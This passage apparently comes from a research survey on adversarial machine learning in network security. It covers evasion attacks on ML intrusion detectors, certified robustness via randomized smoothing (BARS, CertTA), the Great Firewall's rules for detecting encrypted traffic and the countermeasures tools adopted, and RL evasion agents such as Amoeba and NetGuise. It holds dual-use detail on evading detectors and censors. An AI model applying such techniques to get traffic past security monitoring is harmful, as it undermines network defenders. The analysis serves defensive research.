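*A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) presents NetMasquerade, which needs at most ten modification steps to get close to its best success rate. ("Hard-label" means that the attacker learns the detector's decision but not the score behind it.) In the paper's tests, Han and colleagues' attack became much less effective without access to the detector's feature calculation, while NetMasquerade did not. In Han and colleagues' own tests, the evasion rate for port scans fell from 98% to 36% without that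 access. The NetMasquerade paper also criticises attacks that split and pad every packet, because the receiving machine must help reassemble the data, and a spammer can't count on that.

An attacker can also try to use fewer probes. *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) describes an attack that first identifies the features the detector is most sensitive to, then targets them.

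But an attack that evades the detector must also still work. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion* (2026), a scanner learned by trial and error to get past three detectors and was free to choose packets that might be useless for scanning. When it couldn't see the detectors' features, it settled on much the same strategy against all three. About 96% of its probes were ordinary connection requests, sent with delays of less than a second. The paper treats this as one shared strategy rather than three independent discoveries.

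When the scanner could see some of the features, it often switched to packets that normally answer a connection request. They made up 73% of its probes against one detector. A machine that never sent a request will usually reject such an answer whether the port is open or closed, so the scanner would learn little about which ports are open. Counting only evasions would still make the attack look successful.

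### Misleading the attacker

If attackers learn from the detector's responses, a defender can try to make those responses misleading. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, proposed a defence of this kind, called adaptive feature poisoning. Despite the name, it doesn't touch the training data. It adds random noise to the features of incoming traffic before the detector classifies them. A sudden change in response time or processor load counts as a sign of probing, and the defence then adds more noise to the features that look unusual:

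$$\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,\delta_i$$

The noise in feature $i$ lies between $-\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_i$. The deviation from normal traffic is $\delta_i$, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the defence reacts.

Ennaji and colleagues tested three attacks on a detector trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The first probes the detector discreetly, the second builds its disguises on a substitute model, and the third searches for the boundary between benign and malicious:

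| Attack | Accuracy before defence | Accuracy with defence | Attacks caught before | Attacks caught with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85% | 89% | 18% | 3% |
| Substitute model | 25% | 62% | 95% | 42% |
| Boundary search | 17% | 90% | 10% | 1% |

Accuracy rose every time, but the detector caught fewer attacks. About 11% of the flows in the large tests were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alert would be 89.1% accurate. Ennaji and colleagues report the same accuracy for silent probing with the defence and call it a significant improvement.

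Some of the other numbers are inconsistent. The text also gives an accuracy of 89.1% for the substitute-model attack, but the results table lists 61.5%. The boundary search used only 100 flows, too few for a detector to catch 1% of attacks and still be 90% accurate. Ennaji and colleagues say that the defence intervened in only 100 of 1.3 million flows, but the improvement against silent probing corresponds to about 50,000 flows, so it must have come from a version that intervened far more often.

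None of the tests involved an attacker who knew about the noise. Such an attacker could send each probe several times and average the responses, since random noise tends to cancel out. They could also send probes to trigger more noise, then attack while the detector is less reliable.

### Detecting the probes

A defender can also look for the probing. An attacker searching for a weak spot tends to send many slightly different inputs, and stateful detection compares recent inputs to find such a series. According to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), many of these systems save time by only approximating how similar two inputs are. An attacker can therefore design nearly identical inputs that the approximation rates as different. The paper's method adds randomness to the comparison and then checks how the classifier's scores change over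 the series. It detected up to 100% of the probes from four known attacks, with a false-positive rate of up to 6%.

The paper reports that this defence held up against an adaptive attack, OARS. This is stronger evidence than the tests of adaptive feature poisoning provide, but OARS already existed, and Tramèr and colleagues recommend designing a new attack for each defence. The four other attacks were developed for image classifiers. On a network, an attacker could send the probes from many machines so that no single machine produces a recognisable series. A false-positive rate of 6% would also produce too many false alarms on a large network.

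## BARS and CertTA, traffic classifiers with provable guarantees

Adversarial training prepares a model only for the attacks its developers managed to compute. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's decision on a given input. Even an attacker who knows the model and the defence, and chooses an attack after studying both, cannot succeed within that limit. The open questions are how wide the limit is and whether a real intruder has any reason to stay inside it.

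### Voting over noisy copies

Exact proofs require too much computation for large neural networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analysed a method that needs less computation and works with any classifier, because the proof does not depend on how the classifier reaches its decisions.

Suppose a detector labels network flows as benign or malicious. For each flow, it makes many copies of the flow's features and adds noise to each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the detector uses the majority label. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy of a certain malicious flow is labeled "malicious".

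An attacker who shifts the flow's features by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The two clouds overlap, so a small shift can't change many votes. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and its share of malicious votes falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

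where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of that function. Any other classifier with the same $p$ keeps at least as many votes. The majority survives as long as this share exceeds one half, which gives the certified radius:

$$\|\delta\|<R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.9$, the radius is $0.5\times1.28=0.64$. An attacker who shifts the flow by 0.4 can reduce the malicious share to 68% at worst, so the alert stands. The radius shrinks quickly as the vote gets closer:

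| Probability of a malicious vote | Certified radius ($\sigma=0.5$) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.51 | 0.01 |

Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the detector estimates it from a sample. It first uses a few copies to guess the majority label, then a larger, fresh set to compute a lower confidence bound for $p$. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "malicious", the bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.867, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.56. If the bound is one half or less, the detector abstains. The sample size also caps the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies agree, the detector can certify a radius of at most 1.23, and a radius of $4\sigma$ takes about 100,000 copies. The random draws have to be unpredictable, but nothing else has to stay secret, whereas Anagram has to keep its mask secret.

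More noise allows larger radii but destroys information that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues measured 67% ordinary accuracy with $\sigma=0.25$. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, the share of images labelled correctly and certified to that radius, was 49%. With $\sigma=1$, ordinary accuracy fell to 44%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 3 was only 12%.

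An intrusion detector could also enlarge the radius by requiring less than a majority of malicious votes to raise an alert. If the threshold is 10% of the copies, the same derivation gives a radius of $0.5\times(1.28+1.28)=1.28$ for the flow above, twice as large as before. But any benign flow with at least 10% of its copies classified as malicious would also trigger an alert.

### Different noise for each feature

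Cohen's method adds the same amount of noise to every feature. For pixels this is reasonable, but a flow record may contain one feature whose slightest change matters and another that the classifier almost ignores. Noise small enough for the first gives a needlessly small radius for the second. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BARS*, therefore learned a separate noise level $w_i$ for each feature. In the simpler version, BARS-L, the radius for feature $i$ is

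$$r_i=w_i\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $p=0.9$, noise levels of 0.1 and 0.5 give two features radii of 0.13 and 0.64, which are the limits for changing either feature alone. The certified region is an ellipse, so an attacker who changes both features has less room in each. With 100 features, an attacker who changes every feature by the same fraction of its radius reaches the edge of the region when that fraction is one tenth.

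BARS sets the noise levels in two steps. The first adjusts the noise so that copies land near the classifier's decision boundary, while a penalty discourages small noise levels. The second scales all the levels together until the average radius on the training data stops growing. Wang and colleagues tested this on Kitsune and two other systems. CADE flags traffic that belongs to none of the classes it has learned, and ACID sorts flows into benign traffic and several known attacks. Each flow or packet got 10,000 noisy copies. The table shows the certified radius, averaged over features and over test samples, with wrong decisions counted as zero:

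| System and certified traffic | Equal noise | BARS-L | BARS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune, benign (botnet recording) | 0.195 | 0.341 | 0.421 |
| Kitsune, benign (flood recording) | 0.782 | 1.031 | 1.306 |
| CADE, benign | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| ACID, benign | 0.312 | 0.395 | 0.484 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.151 |
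| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.407 | 0.511 |

BARS-G, which has the largest radii, also replaces the normal distribution with others, and this leaves a gap in its guarantee. Its theorem compares the decision on the original flow under one kind of noise with the decision on the altered flow under another, and the second noise depends on what the attacker changed. A defender doesn't know what changed and would use the same noise for both flows, so the theorem doesn't show that the detector in use keeps its decision. For BARS-L, the two kinds of noise are identical and the guarantee holds. The last column also calls for caution because replacing the exact formula for the normal distribution with an approximation, meant to save time, enlarged the BARS-G radius in all ten tests and more than doubled it in eight.

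Averaging the radius over features can also overstate a detector's robustness, because BARS can add a lot of noise to a feature the classifier ignores, which raises the average without making any attack harder. For one flooding attack on ACID, the average radius was 0.186, but the radius for the sender's initial window size, a number in the first packet's header, was 0.052. Features ran from 0 to 1, so the proof covers changes to the window size of up to about 5% of its range, but a sender can choose this number freely.

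A more basic limitation of the Kitsune results is that Wang and colleagues certified only packets that Kitsune had accepted as benign, on the grounds that attacks lie far from the decision boundary. Those certificates show that small changes won't turn a normal packet into a false alarm, but they don't cover evasion, where changes make a malicious packet pass as benign. By this measure, a Kitsune that never raised an alert would have an unlimited radius. Wang and colleagues did hold the F1 score at about 0.98 in one comparison, and the average radius still ranged from 0.46 with 32 autoencoders to 4.55 with two. They interpret this as a trade-off between robustness and a close fit to the data.

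They also retrained ACID on noisy flows and attacked it with changes of up to 0.2 in every feature, well beyond what the average certificate covers. With BARS-L, the share of password-guessing flows that evaded detection fell from 100% to 45% against PGD, but only to 85% against an attack that trains a neural network to generate the changes. BARS-G did about as well.

### Padding, delays and inserted packets

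Inserting one packet can greatly change a classifier's input. Suppose the input lists packet sizes in order, starting with 100, 1,500, 100 and 1,500 bytes. If the attacker inserts a 100-byte dummy packet at the front, the list starts with 100, 100, 1,500 and 100. Three of the first four entries have each changed by 1,400 bytes, although the attacker sent only 100 more bytes. A certificate based on distance between feature values is nearly useless against such insertions, and Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their method, BARS, doesn't work on sequence data.

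*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) certifies a flow against padding, delays and inserted packets together. It makes noisy copies of the flow by applying random versions of the changes an attacker could make. The classifier can use any features of each copy, including statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes. Because these features are computed from the altered traffic, the side effects that make feature-level attacks unrealistic don't invalidate the proof.

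CertTA uses different noise and a different derivation, but a simpler scheme shows how one proof can cover both kinds of change. Suppose every copy randomly drops 90% of the packets, and the classifier labels 95% of the copies of a malicious flow as malicious. The attacker then inserts three dummy packets. All three are dropped from $0.9^3$, or 73%, of the copies, and those copies are exactly as they would have been without the dummies. The classifier therefore still labels at least $0.73\times0.95$, or 69%, of all copies as malicious. This calculation guarantees a malicious majority for up to six dummies. If the copies dropped only half of the packets, the guarantee would fail with one dummy, so the classifier has to learn to recognise attacks from a tenth of their packets.

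Now add normal noise to the packet sizes as well, and let the attacker insert $k$ dummies and pad the real packets by a total distance of $\|\delta\|$. The alert survives if

$$0.9^{k}\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.95)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)>\frac12$$

If the attacker inserts no dummy packets, the proof guarantees detection for padding of up to $1.64\sigma$. This limit falls to $1.16\sigma$ with three dummy packets and $0.08\sigma$ with six. Separate certificates for padding and insertions would miss this interaction. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since developed a general theory for inputs that mix continuous and discrete parts in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*.

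Yan and colleagues tested CertTA on six classifiers, including a supervised version of Kitsune and two built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. They used two public traffic datasets, CICDOH20 and TIISSRC23, and three existing attacks that combine several kinds of change. They report much stronger guarantees against these attacks than the earlier methods equal noise, BARS and RS-Del gave, and describe the loss of performance on clean traffic as "very minimal". Reproducing the main comparison for one classifier on one dataset takes about six hours of computing, but that includes training the models and the attacks, so it is a poor guide to speed on a live link.

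Attackers can still make changes too large for the certificate to cover, so Yan and colleagues add an anomaly detector that should notice heavily altered traffic. They report consistently high success for the combination at varying attack strengths. But only the certificate's protection against small changes is proven. The anomaly detector in their demonstration is Kitsune, which Han and colleagues had already evaded with delays and extra packets. An attacker who makes large changes that look normal might therefore escape both defenses. The three attacks in the test came from work that predates the combination.

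### Noise only where the sender has control

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) applied smoothing to detectors built on large language models, which read a flow's features as text. Li added noise only to features that the sender sets directly, such as ports, flags and outgoing packet sizes. The CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset had 14 of these features, and the HIKARI-2021 dataset had 25.

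Training mattered more than the choice of features. Language models trained on clean flows gave inconsistent answers on noisy copies, and their certified accuracy was 14–33% in three of four tests and 57% in the fourth. After training on noisy flows, certified accuracy was 68–100%. On a third dataset, the same training gave at most 24% until Li increased the number of noisy training copies, which raised certified accuracy to 69% and 76% for the two models. Randomly chosen features did about as well as sender-controlled ones, within two percentage points on average, when training and certification used the same noise.

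Li certified 55–100% of the flows in the first two datasets against an attacker who can change each sender-controlled feature by 5% of its range. The companion study on attacks also allowed changes of 15% and 30%. Certifying a flow against 15% changes to 14 features requires a radius of 0.56. Each noisy copy needs a call to the language model, so Li used only 200 copies to estimate the vote. With that many copies and the standard noise level of 0.25, the radius cannot exceed 0.46, so Li could not have certified any flow against changes of 15% or 30%, however well the model had learned.

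Some changes that a sender can freely make also fall outside the limit. Flags are 0 or 1, so flipping one is a change of length 1, and the median radius was at most 0.96 even with four times the noise. Li's proof assumes that the attacker's budget is too small to flip a flag, but a real sender can flip one whenever the attack still works afterwards. The certificate also assumes that every other feature stays fixed, including flow rates, which change as soon as the sender adds a packet or waits a little longer.

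### Certified mistakes

A certificate applies to the decision on one input, whether or not that decision is correct. If the classifier mistakes a new kind of attack for benign traffic from the start, smoothing can certify it as benign with a large radius. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct decisions, but measuring it requires labelled test data, and the result applies only to the attacks in that data.

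*Certified but fooled breaking certified defenses with ghost certificates* describes attacks that alter an input so that the model misclassifies it and the wrong class receives a large certified radius. The theorem still holds, because the altered input lies outside the certified region of the original, but such attacks undermine one use of BARS. Wang and colleagues suggested treating flows with unusually small radii as probable evasion attempts. In their test, this caught every disguised botnet flow, and 95% of the flagged flows were real attacks. However, the attack they tested didn't take the radius into account. An attack that did could try to move flows well inside the region classified as benign, where the radius is large.

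Like the limits used in adversarial training, a certified distance does not account for how hard a change is for the intruder to make. Smoothing certifies the exact distance to a straight boundary, which is 0.22 for the malicious flow in the earlier two-feature example. Waiting two extra seconds moved that flow by 0.36, more than the certified distance. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security and calls for certificates designed for particular applications. CertTA partly meets this need because its limits are defined in terms of padding, delay and inserted packets, but someone still has to decide how much of each an attacker can tolerate.

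Robustness to poisoning needs a separate proof, because smoothing certifies whatever model comes out of training, including a poisoned one. AIhub's *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (2020) explains how to apply the same idea to the training set, by adding noise to the training data and taking a vote among the models that would result. The first version certified predictions against an attacker who flips training labels. *Cert-SSB* (2025) extends this work to backdoors.

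### The cost of a vote on a busy link

Certifying 1,000 Kitsune packets with BARS-L took 13.8 seconds on a graphics card, or about 72 packets per second, but one of Kitsune's own test recordings, from a small network, averaged about 500. Certification is more manageable for flows, since ACID needed 30 seconds for 10,000 benign flows. At that rate, a network with a million flows a day would need about 50 minutes of computing, provided the flows didn't all arrive at once. Li's method takes 220 language-model calls per flow, or 220 million a day for the same network.

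A defender can save time by certifying a sample of flows in advance and classifying live traffic by vote, without certifying it. Cohen and colleagues needed 100,000 copies and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet photograph, but only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds to classify one. With fewer copies, more votes are too close to decide, and their classifier abstained on 12% of the photographs with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

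They also pointed out that an attacker can cause abstentions by moving an input almost to the edge of its certified region, where the vote is nearly even. An intrusion detector then has to treat the undecided flow as either benign or malicious. If it lets undecided flows through, the attacker evades it without leaving the certified region. If it raises an alert for each one, an abstention rate of 1% on ordinary traffic would add about 10,000 false alarms a day on a network with a million daily flows.

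## The Great Firewall and circumvention tools

China's national filtering system, known as the Great Firewall, inspects connections between China and the rest of the internet and blocks those its operators don't want. Circumvention tools get around it by sending users' traffic through a proxy, a server abroad that fetches blocked pages for them. Here a censor runs the classifier and the adaptive adversary is a person seeking access, but the technical problem is the same as in intrusion detection, which is to pick out rare unwanted connections without blocking too many ordinary ones. Both sides have been adapting for more than a decade, and researchers can observe how by sending test traffic through the firewall and recording what arrives.

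### From fingerprints to random bytes

Some tools are designed to make their traffic look like permitted traffic. The anonymity network Tor used TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, but its opening message offered an unusual list of ciphers. By 2012 the firewall was using that list to detect likely Tor connections. It then connected to the suspected servers itself and checked how they responded, a technique called active probing.

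Other tools, including Shadowsocks, VMess and Obfs4, encrypt every byte from the first packet, which leaves no header to fingerprint. But traffic that looks completely random is unusual, because even TLS connections begin with a partly readable header. In May 2019 the firewall began using the length and randomness of the first packet to find likely Shadowsocks servers, which it then probed. Developers changed their servers so that probes revealed less, and by September 2020 the tools worked again. On 6 November 2021, users reported a new wave of blocking, in which the firewall rarely probed a server before blocking it.

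### Inferring the rules from outside

In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues (2023) worked out the new system's rules by sending specially designed packets from rented machines in China to their own servers in San Francisco. After the firewall detected an unwanted packet, it dropped everything from that client to the same server port for up to three minutes, so the researchers could recognize a block from a run of failed connections.

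In one experiment, each packet repeated a single byte value 100 times. Of the 256 possible values, 40 triggered blocking, and all 40 consist of four ones and four zeros in binary. Another 30 values have the same balance but didn't trigger blocking, and all of them are printable characters, such as letters and digits. The firewall was apparently looking for the even mix of ones and zeros found in random data, with an exception for text. Further experiments revealed five conditions, any one of which was enough for a connection to pass:

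| Condition on the first data packet | Ordinary traffic it protects |
|---|---|
| On average, at most 3.4 or at least 4.6 of the 8 bits in each byte are ones | Protocols with many zeros in their headers |
| The first six bytes are printable | Email and file-transfer protocols that start with text |
| More than half of all bytes are printable | Mostly readable messages |
| More than 20 bytes in a row are printable | Binary data with some text in it |
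| The packet starts like TLS or HTTP | Web traffic |

These are simple heuristics rather than a trained model, so the firewall wasn't a learned agent here. They still catch random data very well. Only about 0.3% of random 200-byte packets would meet any of the conditions by chance.

To check the rules, Wu and colleagues collected 442,928 different packet openings that the rules would block, added random data and sent them through the real firewall. It let only one pass, which revealed another variant of the TLS exemption. The test shows that the rules missed few exemptions, but not whether the firewall blocks traffic that the rules would allow.

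### Blocking a quarter of the connections

The firewall applied these rules sparingly. Wu and colleagues tested 5.5 million internet addresses and found 98% of them unaffected. The affected addresses were concentrated at hosting companies that rent servers to individuals, where people often run proxies. Even there, a matching connection had only a 26.3% chance of being blocked. Proxy users open many connections, however, and the chance of at least one block in ten connections is about 95%. Each block lasts up to three minutes.

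Wu and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate by applying the rules, without blocking anything, to 1.7 billion connections at the University of Colorado. The rules matched about 0.6% of them. These matches were probably false positives, because few people there should need a circumvention tool and many of the matching connections started with the same few bytes, which random data would not do. However, traffic leaving China may differ from traffic on an American campus. Blocking only a quarter of the matches lowers the rate to about 0.16%, not counting the later connections that fail during each three-minute block.

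Blocking at random reduces false positives and correct detections by the same proportion, so the share of blocked connections that belong to proxies does not change. Concentrating on hosting companies raises that share, because proxies are more common there, and so eases the base-rate problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the censor wanted to block fewer ordinary users. Inspecting fewer connections also saves computing power.

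### How the tools responded

On 13 January 2022, Wu and colleagues shared a countermeasure with a group of developers, and by the next day three tools offered it. The tools change the first few bytes of a connection to look like text or a web header, so the packet qualifies for one of the firewall's exemptions. A second countermeasure, in use since October 2022, adds enough ones or zeros that the two are no longer evenly balanced, then shuffles the bits to hide the addition. This adds at most about 18% more data.

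The developers of Outline, one of the tools, reported that its number of servers doubled after they adopted the first countermeasure. Another provider reported going from completely blocked in Iran to 850,000 daily users there. Wu and colleagues called the first countermeasure a stopgap, because the censor could ignore the first few bytes or check whether a server really used TLS. The countermeasure still worked in February 2023, over a year later. The censor couldn't simply remove the exemptions the tools used, because they protected ordinary traffic, but it could have made some of them stricter.

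In a later talk about the paper, Mingshi Wu dated the end of this blocking to 15 March 2023. It had started two days before a Communist Party meeting and ended two days after a period of political meetings marked on his timeline. The censor may tolerate more collateral damage at politically sensitive times, but these two coincidences are weak evidence for that.

By then, the censor had also begun targeting tools whose traffic resembles web traffic. Wu's timeline shows TLS-based blocking from 5 October 2022, and *obfsgen* (2026) cites a 2022 report on large-scale blocking of TLS-based tools. The 2021 system ignored UDP, a simpler way of sending packets, which the newer web protocol QUIC uses. That gap has since narrowed. *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zohaib and colleagues of how the firewall censors QUIC connections based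 on the server name sent at the start. This is a return to fingerprints, since the server name identifies the destination directly.

### Learning from blocked connections

The closest laboratory counterpart is *Amoeba* (Liu, Diallo and Patras, 2023), which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to get traffic past a censor's trained classifiers. The agent disguises traffic from Tor and from V2Ray, a tool that hides connections inside TLS. It chooses a size and a delay for each packet, and can pad the packet or split it into several as long as all the original data arrives in order. It learns from whether the censor accepts the traffic, without access to the features or type of model the censor uses.

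Six types of classifier recognised the undisguised tools almost perfectly. With disguises, the agent evaded the classifiers about 94% of the time on average, and its lowest rate was 87.5%. Decision trees and other models without useful gradients were no safer than neural networks. Disguises that worked on one type of classifier usually worked on similar types too, but less reliably on very different ones.

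Padding usually made up 39–65% of the transmitted data. At 65%, the user sends almost three times as much data as before. The agent was also too slow to disguise every packet as it was sent, because it needed 0.37 milliseconds per packet and two-thirds of the gaps between packets were shorter than that. Liu, Diallo and Patras suggested storing successful patterns of sizes and delays in advance and fitting the user's data into them. Padding then made up 61–76% of the data, and delays accounted for 38–63% of the total time.

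Training took up to 300,000 decisions from the censor. With only 30,000, the average success rate was still 79%. But in that experiment, the agent could identify which decisions it hadn't seen. The Great Firewall's random blocking gives worse feedback, because a connection it recognises but lets through looks the same as one it accepts. At a blocking probability of 26.3%, the agent would have to use a pattern 15 times without being blocked to establish with 99% confidence that it was safe. It would also need many addresses on both sides of the firewall to continue after each block.

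The six classifiers never changed during the tests. Liu, Diallo and Patras noted that a censor could retrain on the disguised traffic and make the agent's strategy useless, and that the agent would then have to retrain too. They left open whether either side would eventually win.

### Evasion without queries

*NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) tested several rounds of this kind. Its attacker trains a neural network against a substitute classifier, using separately collected traffic, and then uses the network's disguises on the deployed classifier. Because the attacker never queries the deployed classifier, it avoids the repeated blocks that Amoeba's agent needs for learning, but its disguises have to work without having been tested on that classifier.

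The censor decides after at most 30 packets. NetGuise is designed to make a connection look like a particular permitted application, which is harder than avoiding the correct label. It first picks an example of that application's traffic that the original traffic can be made to resemble using only padding and delays. A neural network then sets how much padding and delay to add to each packet. NetGuise can add at most 30% more data and 50% more time, and it can't split, remove, insert or reorder packets. A proxy at each end of the connection applies the changes.

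These rules make some disguises much easier than others. Video streaming uses large packets, so padding can make an internet call look like streaming. Making a call look like a chat depends more on delays and works less often.

The success rate depends heavily on whether NetGuise can see future packets:

| Traffic | Sees all 30 packets in advance | Sees only packets so far |
|---|---|---|
| VPN connections | 82.0% | 33.2% |
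| Mobile apps | 81.8% | 5.6% |

The first method is rarely possible on a live connection, because many later packets are replies to earlier ones, and Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy present its results as an upper bound. The lower figures count a disguise as successful only if the censor mistook it for the chosen application. If any wrong label counts, the rates are 56.3% and 41.9%, but some of those labels may belong to other blocked applications.

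They also tested a version of Amoeba on the VPN connections under the packet-by-packet rules, and it succeeded only 13.9% of the time. It could no longer split packets or add unlimited padding, and it had to imitate a chosen application. The drop from 94% shows how much an evasion rate depends on the limits placed on the attacker.

### Four rounds of retraining

In the retraining experiment, the attacker trained a new version of NetGuise for each round. The censor then trained a new classifier on its original data plus an equal amount of the latest disguised traffic, correctly labelled. Both sides saw examples of the other's output from the previous round, which gives the attacker more information than in the other tests. The table compares NetGuise with the strongest rival attack, PANTS-BB:

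| Times the censor had retrained | NetGuise succeeds | PANTS-BB succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.4% | 61.5% |
| 1 | 62.8% | 32.8% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 43.5% | 17.8% |

Each retraining helped the censor a little over half as much as the one before. If that pattern continued, NetGuise's success rate would level off just below 40%, though four rounds are too few to be confident. The attacker also saw all 30 packets in advance, so a real tool would probably do worse.

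The experiment assumes that the censor has correct labels, even for traffic that its classifier missed. This is plausible if a tool is public, because the censor can download it and generate labelled examples. Training the classifier only on disguises from the latest round is a bigger weakness. Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter repeatedly lost its ability to detect old tricks, which suggests that an attacker might succeed by returning to an earlier disguise, though the experiment didn't test this.

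Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy also tried changing what the classifier sees:

| What the classifier sees | F1 score on ordinary tests | NetGuise succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes, timing and directions of 30 packets | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| The same for 50 packets | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| The same for 100 packets | 97.7% | 26.1% |
| Timing and directions of 30 packets | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| Directions of 30 packets | 41.5% | 2.7% |

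Waiting for more packets hardly affects the F1 score, so it looks like the best defence, but the improvement may not last. NetGuise still disguised only the first 30 packets, and an attacker who knew about the change would disguise the later ones too. Waiting also lets more of an unwanted connection through before the censor can act.

Packet direction is the most stable feature because NetGuise can't change it. The remaining 2.7% are therefore mistakes the classifier would make without any disguise. An attacker like Amoeba's agent might do much better, because it can split packets and so change the sequence of directions. The classifier's low F1 score also makes it a poor choice for the censor. It still recognised about 93% of the blocked traffic, so many of its errors must involve other traffic, and some of those would probably block permitted applications.

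Censors could also combine different kinds of evidence. NetGuise leaves the TLS handshake unchanged, so a connection might have a streaming service's packet sizes but another application's handshake. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy acknowledge that a censor could look for this mismatch, but they didn't test NetGuise against such a censor.

### The cost of blocking ordinary users

Censors make a political decision about how much collateral damage to accept. *obfsgen* cites an analysis by the outage-monitoring project IODA that lists internet shutdowns in Iran in 2019, 2022, 2025 and 2026. A complete shutdown stops every circumvention tool but also cuts off people who don't use one. The Great Firewall's operators were more selective in 2021, leaving most addresses alone and letting most matching connections through.

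Most laboratory censors do not have to make this choice. In the Amoeba experiments, the neural networks blocked any connection they rated more likely to be a tunnel than ordinary traffic, which treats blocking a legitimate user as no worse than missing a tunnel. The NetGuise results include no false-positive rates for the retrained classifiers. Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy warn that stricter classifiers may block more permitted traffic, so a real censor might have to give up some of the improvement from retraining to avoid blocking too many legitimate users.

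If the censor used the retrained classifier but blocked as selectively as the Great Firewall, it would stop only about 12% of disguised connections at the first attempt. After four rounds, the classifier recognised about 44.5% of them, and the censor would block each of those with a probability of 26.3%.

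## Trained network defenders in CAGE Challenge 2 and a cyber range

A security team that finds an intruder has more options than a censor, which only decides whether to let a connection through. The team can isolate a machine, restore it from a clean copy or set up a decoy, a fake service that triggers an alert when attacked. These responses disrupt a network in use, so a false alarm can shut down a working server as well as waste an analyst's time. They also change what the intruder can do next, so researchers train automated defenders by reinforcement learning, which takes later consequences into account. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender trained this way that is in production use. Nearly all the evidence about these defenders comes from simulators and small test networks.

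### A game with hidden information

Researchers model the contest as a partially observable game. The network's state includes every machine, process and foothold, but neither side sees all of it. The defender sees alerts and system information, and the attacker sees only the machines it has discovered. At each step, each side picks an action based on what it has seen and done so far. The two actions, with some randomness, determine the next state and each side's reward.

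A policy is a rule for choosing these actions. Let $U_D(d,a)$ be the defender's average total reward when defender policy $d$ meets attacker policy $a$, and $U_A(d,a)$ the attacker's. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of policies as the most that either side could gain by switching to a best response:

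$$\varepsilon(d,a)=\max\Big\{\max_{d'}U_D(d',a)-U_D(d,a),\;\;\max_{a'}U_A(d,a')-U_A(d,a)\Big\}$$

Suppose each side has two policies, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses:

| Defender's loss | Direct attacker | Stealthy attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for an alert | 2 | 10 |
| Restore machines regularly | 6 | 4 |

A defender trained against the direct attacker learns to wait and loses 2. If the attacker switches to stealth, the loss rises to 10, so the exploitability is 8. Retraining against the stealthy attacker teaches the defender to restore machines regularly, which cuts the loss to 4. But the attacker can then go back to the direct approach and gain 6, and the next retraining teaches the defender to wait again.

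As in the channel game, the defender can escape this cycle by choosing at random. If it waits in 20% of games and restores in the rest, either attacker causes an average loss of 5.2.

A simulated network allows too many policies to list in a table like this, so researchers have to train an attacker to find an approximate best response. The trained attacker may miss better strategies, so its gain is only a lower bound on exploitability.

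### Two scripted attackers

The CAGE challenges are public contests in which participants build defenders for simulated networks. The organisers supply the attackers, which *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes as crafted for each specific scenario. CAGE Challenge 2, from 2022, has 13 machines in three subnets:

| Subnet | Machines |
|---|---|
| User | Five ordinary computers |
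| Enterprise | Three servers and the defender's own machine |
| Operational | One critical server and three other machines |

The attacker starts on a user computer. To take over another machine, the attacker has to find that machine, look for a vulnerable service on it, exploit the service and then gain full privileges. Once the attacker has done this on the critical server, it can disrupt the service that runs there.

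The defender monitors the network every turn. It can also analyse a machine, remove malicious programs, restore the machine or deploy one of seven decoys. A perfect score is zero, and the defender loses points for every machine the attacker holds, more for a disruption of the critical service, and some for every restoration, because restoring a machine interrupts its users.

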